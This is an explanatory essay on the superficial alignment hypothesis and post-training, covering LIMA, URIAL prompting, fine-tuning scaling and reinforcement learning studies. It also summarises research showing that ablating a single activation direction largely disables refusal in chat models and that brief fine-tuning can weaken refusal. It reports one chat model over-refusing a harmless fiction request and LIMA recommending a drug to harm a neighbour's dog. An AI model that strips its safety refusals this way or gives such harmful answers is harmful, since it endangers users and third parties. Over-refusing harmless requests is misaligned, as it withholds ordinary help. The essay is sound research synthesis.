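# Refusal Directions and the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

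## Base models, post-training and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a large language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. Post-training, which then turns the model into an assistant, does little more than select a format and a style. A refusal direction is a pattern in such an assistant's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In many models, refusal of harmful requests depends on this one pattern, and most refusals stop when researchers remove it. The hypothesis came from training experiments, and the refusal direction came from research on the internals of networks. The two ideas seem to fit together well, though how well depends on what "superficial" means, and researchers have used the word in at least three different ways.

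### From base model to chat model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To produce text, software picks a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

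p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor depends on everything before it, so changing the first token changes the context for all later tokens, even if the model still continues any given context in the same way.

In pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights (its learned parameters) so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge collection of text. For the large open model that *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) documents, the collection ran to 14.8 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, and all it does is continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then drifts on to the governor of Florida, an executive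 order and the calendar of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, gets the same words, answers in two sentences and stops. Both models produce the right name. (It is a friendly example for the hypothesis, since naming a president calls for no new ability.)

Post-training covers everything between those two models, and Lambert divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective of pre-training but applies it to example conversations, usually computing the loss only on the answers. Special tokens mark the start and end of each speaker's turn, and the model learns to respond within that template. In preference training, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model to predict which response is preferred, then use reinforcement learning to make responses that score highly more likely. Reinforcement learning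 with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose outcomes software can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers.

Fine-tuning pushes the model towards one particular text, token by token. Preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. Its usual objective has a brake built in:

reward − β × KL(current model, starting model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes a chat model for moving away from the model it started from. When the two models are close, some of that closeness is therefore what the developers intended.

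The amount of data used in post-training varies widely. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the standard recipe, used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a small reinforcement learning run on about 10,000 prompts.

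### Refusal and the residual stream

Chat models refuse harmful requests because developers train them to. For example, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023), which introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, included 13 toxic or malevolent prompts in its training set, with answers that decline all or part of the request and explain why. Refusals also tend to be formulaic. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) could detect many of them by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Besides producing such phrases, the model has to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one, and that distinction has to lead it to decline. Post-training might create both the distinction and its link to declining, or it might only connect a distinction that the base model already makes to wording it has encountered many times.

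To look for those parts inside a model, one needs the residual stream. A transformer, the network design behind these models, turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a component called an MLP, which processes each token's vector on its own. Neither of them replaces the vector. They add to it:

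x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x′ + MLP(x′)

The residual stream is a vector that each layer adds to. Whatever an early layer adds stays there for later layers to use, unless another layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

A direction in the residual stream is a vector r of length one, and the component of an activation x along r is their dot product. For example, with two numbers instead of thousands, if x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the component is 3. Ablation sets this component to zero, which leaves (0, 4). Steering adds a multiple of r, so adding 2r gives (5, 4). Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions, and Arditi and colleagues cite work on concepts including truth, humour, sentiment and the language of a text. For refusal, the candidate direction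 is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. The averages of almost any two sets of prompts will differ somehow, so the evidence that this direction represents refusal comes from what a model does after someone ablates it or steers with it.

### The wording of 2023

Zhou and colleagues proposed the hypothesis alongside an experiment in which they fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 examples. They claimed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when it interacts with users. They reasoned that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model. "Alignment" here means making a model behave like an assistant, which is much narrower than its meaning in AI safety. *Operationalising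 the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid that confusion.

They also object that the original wording left "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" without precise definitions. A long chain of thought, the step-by-step working that many current models write out before they answer, is a format, yet Lambert points out that base models that learn it through reinforcement learning score higher on a range of reasoning tests. The 2023 wording doesn't settle whether such a model has learned a format or a capability. Refusal is just as hard to classify, because the apology looks like format, recognising a dangerous request looks like knowledge, and the disposition to decline fits neither word well.

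The hypothesis's loose terms also make it easy to restate in a stronger form. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, split it into three parts: a model learns its knowledge entirely in pre-training, post-training is largely about style and adds no new capabilities, and a small number of examples can saturate performance on a task. They conclude that the hypothesis is an over-simplification at best. But their version changes "almost entirely" to "entirely", and changes tuning a model "sufficiently" to saturating its performance, which is much harder to achieve. Some of the disagreement over the hypothesis is about these stronger versions. The evidence for the hypothesis is also limited. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that fine-tuning on few examples, or prompting alone, shows only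 that superficial methods can achieve alignment to some degree, and leaves open how much of ordinary alignment is superficial.

### Origin, size and position

Three claims now go under the name "superficial":

- The claim about origin: post-training reuses abilities and representations that the base model already has.
- The claim about size: post-training needs little data, few changed parameters or little information.
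- The claim about position: post-training changes mainly the first few tokens of a response.

The main claim of Zhou and colleagues is about where a model's abilities come from. Their corollary is about how much fine-tuning data alignment needs, and it requires the extra assumption that teaching a model to select among its existing abilities takes few examples. Their formulation does not mention position.

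Lambert accepts the claim about origin but rejects the claim about size. He believes that base models determine the vast majority of a final model's potential and that post-training draws it out. But he thinks the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong, because drawing out that potential takes a lot of work. He compares post-training to the work of a Formula 1 team that starts the season with a fixed chassis and engine and spends the year improving everything around them. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 in a second version, after changes made almost entirely in post-training.

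Vergara-Browne and colleagues find three kinds of argument in earlier work that post-training changes a model only slightly: few examples are enough, few parameters need to change, or a good prompt works without changing the weights. These arguments need a common measure of size, so they use the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to reach a given score. A short program does not by itself show that an ability came from pre-training, because a single training example can teach a model a name that appears nowhere in its pre-training text.

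*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect early tokens to matter most. It defines an alignment score, the probability that a completed response meets some standard such as safety, and derives how a small change in next-token preferences at each position affects that score. One factor in the result is q(1 − q), where q is the probability, given the text so far, that the finished response will meet the standard. This factor is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and about 0.02 when q is 0.98. After an apology and "I can't help with that", the outcome is usually close to settled, so later changes barely affect the score. Huang and colleagues emphasise a different factor, the probability of the preceding text, which is typically larger for short prefixes. But this probability sums to one over all possible prefixes at every position, so it cannot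 favour early tokens on its own. The derivation covers only how much a change at each position would affect the score, and where post-training actually makes its changes is an empirical question.

The claims about origin and size can hold while the claim about position fails. Suppose a developer trains a base model never to write a word containing the letter e. The vocabulary, grammar and facts behind its answers all come from pre-training, so the claim about origin holds. The claim about size also holds, because a filter of a few lines of code could enforce the same rule. The claim about position fails, because the base model would readily go back to writing "the" at any point in the response. A rule to answer in French would have been a poorer test. Every word of the response would differ from an English one, but after the first few French words the base model would probably continue in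 French too, so the two models would differ mainly in how they begin. The claim about position can also hold while the other two fail. A long and expensive training run might give a model a wholly new ability to check proofs, and the effect might show in a single token, "valid" or "invalid".

### What a refusal direction could show

Arditi and colleagues found, in 13 open chat models, that erasing a single direction from the residual stream largely disables refusal while doing little harm to other abilities. If the result of so much safety training can depend on one direction, the training seems to add a simple switch to the base model and leave its knowledge almost unchanged.

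The claims about origin, size and position each need further evidence. Testing the claim about origin requires checking whether base models already have the refusal direction before post-training, and whether it has any effect there. Testing the claim about size requires measuring how much training had to change the model to produce refusal, which may be far more than it takes to break it. Testing the claim about position requires comparing chat models with their base models token by token, because Arditi and colleagues ablate the direction at every token at once, which cannot show where in the response a change occurs.

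The age of the evidence also matters, because most of the founding studies used open models from 2023 and 2024. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the original LLaMA, and Arditi and colleagues worked with chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Post-training was then often a small share of training compute. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts it at 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU hours, less than 0.2 per cent. That figure somewhat understates the post-training involved, since DeepSeek used those hours partly to transfer reasoning ability from its R1 series, which had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning.

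Since then reinforcement learning has become a large undertaking. Lambert puts it at 147,000 GPU hours for DeepSeek R1, about 5 per cent of what pre-training the base model took. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives a cost of $2.6 million for reinforcement learning on the larger one, whose score on the software-engineering benchmark DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during this training. Lambert expects the view that post-training draws out existing potential to remain correct only for lighter recipes. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) suggests a division of labour in which minimal fine-tuning teaches form and reinforcement learning improves reasoning, though its experiments used a model of only about one billion parameters. These findings concern reasoning far more than refusal. A developer can spend millions on reinforcement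 learning for code and leave the mechanism of refusal much as it was, or change it unintentionally, and only tests on the newer models can show which has happened.

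## Fine-tuning on few examples and on many

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA ("less is more for alignment") by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. They used no preference training or reinforcement learning. They wanted varied prompts with answers in a uniform style. They took 400 pairs from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves, in the voice of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, they used only answers that were between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long and not in the first person.

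For the main test, crowd workers read pairs of responses to 300 new prompts, one from LIMA and one from another model, and picked the better one or declared a tie. LIMA won or tied on 43 per cent of the prompts against GPT-4, 46 per cent against Claude, 58 per cent against Google's Bard and 65 per cent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. GPT-4 won outright on the other 57 per cent of its prompts. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses individually, and judged half of them excellent and six of them failures.

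GPT-4 and LIMA have different base models, so comparing them mixes the effects of pre-training and post-training. Alpaca is a more useful comparison. Zhou and colleagues reproduced it by fine-tuning LIMA's base model, the 65B LLaMA, on 52,000 examples, and the crowd workers still tended to prefer LIMA. Since the pre-training was identical, the difference has to come from the fine-tuning data.

But the two datasets differ in quality as well as size. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained a 7B LLaMA on sets of 2,000 examples and had ChatGPT grade its responses for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Training on filtered Stack Exchange answers raised the score by half a point compared with unfiltered ones. Stack Exchange's varied prompts also led to higher scores than wikiHow's, which are all "how to" questions. The score stayed flat when the researchers increased the filtered data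 up to sixteenfold.

A smaller result about conversation may support the hypothesis better than the well-known 43 per cent figure. LIMA's training set contained only single exchanges, and in six of ten test conversations the model lost track of the user's request within three turns. The researchers retrained it with 30 dialogues added, which raised the share of excellent replies from 45 to 76 per cent and cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model to follow a conversation from nothing. The model probably picked up this ability from pre-training text and learned from the dialogues when to use it.

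### What a small training set can teach

When fine-tuning on a few examples produces an ability that those examples could not have taught, it is sound to infer that the model already had the ability. Zhou and colleagues asked LIMA for a stand-up routine about the utility company Pacific Gas and Electric in the style of the comedian George Carlin. LIMA wrote a passable one, although its fine-tuning examples included no similar task, so its knowledge of Carlin and utilities must have come from pre-training. On 20 prompts unlike any in the fine-tuning set, the researchers rated 45 per cent of LIMA's responses excellent and 20 per cent failures, close to its usual standard.

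This inference does not always hold, because a few examples can also teach something new. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the pre-training data of Llama 3 8B ends. For each event they wrote a direct question (which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify?) and one that needed a further step (who is that artist's father?). Fine-tuning on the 100 events raised the model's score on the direct questions from 8 to 65 per cent. The model had memorised these answers, since the direct questions were themselves the training prompts, but it had not learned them in pre-training. On the two-step questions, which were not in the training data, its score rose from 12 to 37 per cent.

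A hundred facts are a negligible part of what a language model knows, so this experiment doesn't contradict the original claim that models learn their knowledge "almost entirely" during pretraining. But it does show that we can't infer that a model learned something in pretraining just because the fine-tuning set was small. This training set was a tenth the size of LIMA's, and its content was new to the model.

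Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that post-training for reasoning makes a model better at absorbing new knowledge. They tuned a copy of the model on multi-step questions about older facts, then taught it the same 100 events as the base model. The tuned copy scored 55 per cent on the two-step questions, and the base model scored 37. But before learning the events, the tuned copy had already scored 27 per cent and the base model 12. Learning the events therefore added 28 points for the tuned copy and 25 for the base model, a difference too small to mean anything with 100 questions.

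Their case is stronger when the prompt includes the event. The base model then scored 34 per cent on the two-step questions, and the copy with reasoning training scored 71 per cent. Some of that 37-point gap reflects ordinary question answering, because a base model tuned on LIMA's general chat examples scored 48 per cent under the same conditions, 14 points above the original base model.

Another weakness of LIMA's evidence is that preference ratings reward style. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The mathematics version answered 46.5 per cent of the GSM8K test problems correctly and the LIMA version 14.7 per cent. They then had GPT-4o compare the two sets of responses, using the judging prompt from the LIMA experiments. GPT-4o picked the LIMA version's response 84.4 per cent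 of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24 per cent. It must therefore have preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16 per cent of the problems.

Ratings are not always this misleading. When the researchers repeated the comparison with multi-step questions, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model by 57 per cent to 20. Most of LIMA's own test prompts were open-ended requests for advice or writing, where style is rightly part of quality. The 43 per cent is good evidence that a small dataset can produce a pleasant and competent assistant, but it is not evidence about whether that assistant can do mathematics.

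### Scores that keep rising

To find out how far more data helps, Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, in most cases from 100 up to several thousand. They tested mathematics, multi-step questions, coding and instruction following, and scored each on a standard benchmark. The scores rose roughly as a power law:

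P = a × D^(1/b)

Here P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants that the researchers fitted for each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. With 100 examples, the formula gives 19.47 × 100^(1/7.66), or about 35.5 per cent. Every further tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by 10^(1/7.66), which is 1.35, and every doubling multiplies it by about 1.09. The same model has a much larger b for coding, 23.43, so its coding score climbs far more slowly:

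| Fine-tuning examples | Mathematics, fitted score | Coding, fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35.5 | 33.0 |
| 1,000 | 48.0 | 36.4 |
| 10,000 | 64.8 | 40.2 |

The last figure in the mathematics column is a slight extrapolation, because that dataset has only 7,500 examples. How superficial post-training looks depends on the task. In mathematics, fine-tuning can clearly achieve more than it does with 1,000 examples. In coding, a hundred times as much data adds about seven points, which a supporter of the superficial alignment hypothesis could accept.

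The evidence that scores rise with more fine-tuning examples is stronger than the evidence that they follow a power law. A power law never levels off, and under this one Llama 3 8B would reach a perfect mathematics score at about 280,000 examples, so the real curve has to flatten at some point. The researchers also had only a handful of dataset sizes for each curve, too few to rule out other slowly rising functions.

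The flat line in LIMA's ablation and these rising curves can both be right, since ChatGPT graded helpfulness in LIMA's ablation while the benchmarks score correct answers. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling. That fits the hypothesis for style but contradicts the strong version, in which a small dataset saturates a task. They also report that total mistakes correlate more closely with reasoning errors than with format errors (an r² of 0.98 against 0.93 in mathematics), but this difference is very weak evidence because each correlation is based on only four models.

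A fine-tuned model can make fewer reasoning errors without having gained a new ability to reason. Raghavendra and colleagues allow that the models may only be learning to apply their reasoning more effectively. If a base model solves a problem on one attempt in five and the fine-tuned model solves it on four in five, their scores differ widely, but the base model could evidently solve the problem too.

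### Reinforcement learning and the base model's reach

Fine-tuning always brings in text from outside, which makes it hard to say what the model already had. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards offers a cleaner test, because the model learns from its own attempts. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, samples a group of attempts at each problem and gives each attempt the weight

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

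If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. This gives us good reason to suspect that such training can only amplify what the base model already does sometimes.

The usual check is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 2 per cent, that chance is 2 per cent for one attempt and over 99 per cent for 256. Training can make a model far more reliable on average while reducing the number of problems it solves in many attempts. For example, if there are two such problems and training raises p to 90 per cent on the first but lowers it to zero on the second, average pass@1 rises from 2 to 45 per cent, while pass@256 falls from 99 to 50 per cent.

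Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found something like this in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. With one attempt, the models that had gone through reinforcement learning were ahead. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the models they started from caught up and overtook them. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, a 32B base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, Yue and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-style problems that they had kept out of training:

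| GRPO training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The success rate on a first attempt nearly tripled, but the set of problems the model could solve given many attempts shrank slightly. The shrinking is less consistent than the improvement. Three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared on these problems matched the base model at 256 attempts or scored a fraction above it. None of them made a substantial number of new problems solvable. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, all but one of which its starting model also solved.

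With enough attempts, a model can also reach a right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) raises this objection and proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a success only if the chain of thought is also correct. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and checked the reasoning on the hardest problems by hand. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such GSM8K problems and for five of six competition problems. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the result, but the hand checks covered only 31 problems, so the stricter measure is still useful.

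*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics. It identifies 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but that the trained model got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts. Much of the gain from short training runs came from formatting, while longer training modestly improved reasoning.

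Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which developers fine-tune a model on long solutions written by a stronger one, did expand the range of problems a model could solve. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The training data contained reasoning that the smaller model would not have found by itself, so the claim that a model's abilities come from pretraining fits reinforcement learning in these experiments but fits distillation badly. Many post-training recipes use both methods.

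### Skills in combination

Yue and colleagues received a runner-up award for best paper at the NeurIPS conference, and many researchers have since tested how general the finding is. Part of the argument concerns what "within reach" means. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states the exact limit: standard training of this sort cannot produce outputs that had zero probability at the start. A language model's output probabilities are almost never exactly zero, so this limit rules out very little. The practical limit is whether a success turns up in the number of attempts that someone can feasibly run.

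On long tasks this makes "amplifying" and "creating" hard to tell apart. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right half the time completes about one attempt in a million, and would almost certainly fail all of 1,024 attempts. If training raises each step to 95 per cent, the model completes more than one attempt in three. Training has only changed the probability of steps the base model could already take, but anyone using the two models would say only one of them can do the task.

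Experiments on combining skills test this directly, and their results appear to conflict. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models two functions, f and g, separately and never showed them f(g(x)). According to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and this ability transferred to new settings. By contrast, the models in *Select and Improve* (2026) had the individual skills for a chain of algebra problems, but reinforcement learning did not improve their performance on the chains until fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. The models then learned chains of three to five parts. *OMEGA* (2025) also finds that strong gains on isolated mathematical skills mostly fail to carry over to problems that need two of them together. On problems that need a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

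A small experiment by Qu offers a way to reconcile these findings. It uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Qu trained three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to perform each operation almost perfectly, but never trained them on problems that combined the two. When tested on 150 combined problems, none of the models solved any, even with 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, two models remained at zero and the third, Gemma, reached 48 per cent.

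The reason for the exception was in the training logs. Before training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were enough for reinforcement learning to start from. To give the other two models a starting point, Qu fine-tuned them on 100 mixed examples. This brought their first-attempt success to only 5 or 6 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 31 per cent for one and 45 per cent for the other.

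On this account, reinforcement learning can build a combination that the model almost never produced before, provided that it comes up at least occasionally in training. That would fit the results of both Yuan and colleagues and *Select and Improve* if successes turned up by chance in one setting and never in the other. The account also bears on LIMA. A hundred examples took two of Qu's models from no observed successes to some, and 300 took one of them to a first-attempt success rate of 75 per cent. The dataset could be small because the models already had both operations, but they did not have the combination in any usable form. Whether they gained a new ability depends on whether "ability" means the separate operations or their combination, which the superficial alignment hypothesis has never specified.

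The starting point also matters in other ways. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to unfinished checkpoints of a 1B model and concludes that many common beliefs about reinforcement learning are artifacts of the current training pipeline. By Qu's summary, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning mainly sharpened what the model already did, as in the work of Yue and colleagues, while reinforcement learning applied directly could also raise success over many attempts. But most of the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had also gone straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, and the set of problems they could solve didn't expand, so the order of training can't be the whole explanation. The length of training may also matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier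 work in which longer, carefully controlled runs did expand that set, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether scaling up would do so.

Some researchers have looked for new abilities inside the networks, with mixed results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes the distribution of outputs but not the internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracks features, which are recurring patterns in a model's activations, and identifies 13 whose association with reasoning was near zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. It interprets these as behaviours that training built from scratch. The finding doesn't establish this, because a feature with no measurable link to reasoning could still have existed in the base model and served some other purpose.

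*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports a result for mathematics that differs from those for refusal. Removing a small set of arithmetic features badly damaged the model's accuracy, but injecting the same features into the base model recovered only a small fraction of the gain from training. Features can therefore be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient to produce it, so a refusal direction needs testing for both necessity and sufficiency.

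For reasoning, the claim that abilities come from pretraining holds up well for short reinforcement learning runs on small open models, but less well for distillation and combinations of skills. Nearly all of these experiments used models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and problems with a single checkable answer, so they are a poor guide to the much larger training runs companies now pay for.

### Refusal from thirteen examples

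Refusal is a simpler behaviour than multi-step mathematics, and LIMA's training set had only 13 examples of it. Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts from the test set and judged 80 per cent of the responses safe. Ten of the prompts had malicious intent, and LIMA handled six of these safely, such as by declining to give out a celebrity's address. But it recommended a drug to a user who wanted to slip something undetectable into the food of a neighbour's barking dog. The researchers noticed that LIMA was more likely to fail when the malicious intent was implicit.

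Six safe responses out of ten would be a poor record for a public chatbot. The main comparison could hardly have revealed this, because six unsafe responses are only 2 per cent of 300. The safety test also lacks a control, since Zhou and colleagues give no figure for a model trained without the 13 examples. Some of the caution may therefore have come from the other 987 examples or from the base model. Instructions and examples in a prompt can make a base model behave like an assistant without further training. The result is consistent with a small amount of data being enough for overt cases, but it gives no reason to think the same amount would cover disguised ones.

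Small amounts of further fine-tuning can also weaken refusal in a chat model. This supports a limited form of the claim about size, that a change requiring little data can be enough to undo the behaviour. It does not show that the original training made only a small change, since breaking a behaviour can be much easier than building it. Counting examples is also a rough measure because one example can carry far more information than another, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues use bits to measure the change.

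The origin of a model's ability to recognise harmful requests remains an open question. Brief fine-tuning might damage this ability, or it might leave it intact and break only its link to declining. Both would produce the same drop in refusals. Even if the ability survived, it could have come from pre-training or from later safety training, and the number of examples needed to weaken refusal doesn't distinguish between the two.

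## Prompting base models to behave like assistants

Even a training set with 13 refusals changes a model's weights, so the model may have learned to refuse from those examples. In-context alignment removes that doubt because it uses only instructions and examples in the prompt, leaving the pre-trained weights unchanged. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) describes an early version that gave the 13B Llama 2 base model an average of 9.4 example conversations, retrieved to suit each question.

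### The URIAL prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, replaced retrieval with a single fixed prompt. The default prompt for their method, URIAL, is 1,011 tokens (671 words) long. It opens with instructions, adapted from a prompt for Llama 2's chat models, that introduce a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant. According to these instructions, the assistant's answers should be helpful, honest, well structured and engaging, and should not contain harmful, unethical or illegal content "even if it may be helpful". The assistant may also decline to discuss some controversial topics.

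Three example conversations follow. In one, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant refuses, sympathises, and suggests talking to someone trusted or going to the authorities. The other two cover how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights and common types of renewable energy. Lin and colleagues gave the answers a friendly opening, a numbered list where appropriate, and a closing summary. They chose this style after finding that chat models differ from base models mostly in their preference for such stylistic tokens. The user's question goes at the end of the prompt, and the base model continues the text.

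They tried the prompt on the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. GPT-4 rated the responses to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT rated the safety of the responses to another 200 requests, all malicious or designed to provoke harmful output. The published averages include safety, so the quality column below gives the mean of the other five ratings.

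| Model and method | Quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, question template only | 3.16 | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 7B, plain examples | 3.42 | 1.97 |
| Llama 2 7B, retrieved examples | 4.03 | 2.17 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL | 4.34 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL with eight examples | 4.25 | 4.97 |
| Llama 2 7B, official chat model | 4.36 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B, URIAL | 4.58 | 4.92 |
| Mistral 7B, official chat model | 4.38 | 4.75 |
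| Llama 2 70B, question template only | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2 70B, URIAL with one example | 4.57 | 4.88 |
| Llama 2 70B, URIAL | 4.69 | 4.96 |
| Llama 2 70B, official chat model | 4.60 | 5.00 |

The prompted base models matched or slightly beat their fine-tuned versions in quality. Human annotators compared the outputs for 100 requests and rated them equal in 71 per cent of cases for Mistral and 75 per cent for Llama 2 70B. In the remaining cases, they preferred the URIAL output more often than the fine-tuned model's.

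Retrieved examples brought Llama 2 7B most of the way to its chat model in quality but left its safety score at 2.17, so a base model can write like an assistant and still comply with harmful requests. URIAL's prompt adds a written rule and an example of a refusal. Llama 2 70B seems to have needed only the rule, because it scored 4.88 on safety when the renewable energy conversation was the only example. The 7B model gained more from examples, and its safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97 when Lin and colleagues added five, one of them about safety.

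These ratings aren't refusal rates, and they don't penalize a model for declining harmless requests. Lin and colleagues report one case in which the chat version of Llama 2 70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, while the base model with URIAL suggested ten.

### What comes from the weights and what comes from the prompt

With fixed weights, everything in a response comes either from pre-training or from the prompt, and anyone can read the prompt. That is why URIAL is better evidence about origin than LIMA is. Asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral 7B with URIAL gave the new name, the month of the change and the company's reasons. None of that is in the prompt, so the model must have learned it in pre-training. (The fine-tuned Mistral replied that Facebook had not changed its name.)

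The inference is weaker for refusal, because the prompt contains a refusal and a rule that calls for more refusals. Suppose the prompt instead contained a rule against discussing gardening and an example of a polite refusal to talk about roses. A capable base model would probably decline to talk about tulips. This would show that the model can recognize tulips as a gardening topic and apply a rule in its prompt, not that pre-training had made it averse to gardening.

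URIAL's safety scores similarly suggest that the base models could recognise many requests as harmful and word a suitable refusal, but they don't show that the models were disposed to refuse. With only a question template, Llama 2 scored about 1.5 for safety at both sizes, so it evidently complied with most of the harmful requests unless the prompt gave it a reason not to.

### Larger gaps on MT-Bench

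Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models and on MT-Bench, an established benchmark of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. The fine-tuned version had the higher average in all nine pairs that they compared. Five of the pairs show the pattern:

| Model | URIAL, turn 1 | Fine-tuned, turn 1 | URIAL, turn 2 | Fine-tuned, turn 2 |
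|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher on the first turn only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the 70B chat model's first-turn score rose by 1.59, while the prompted base model's rose by 0.10. Post-training may have added more to the newer family, or URIAL's 2023 prompt may draw out less of what a better base model can do.

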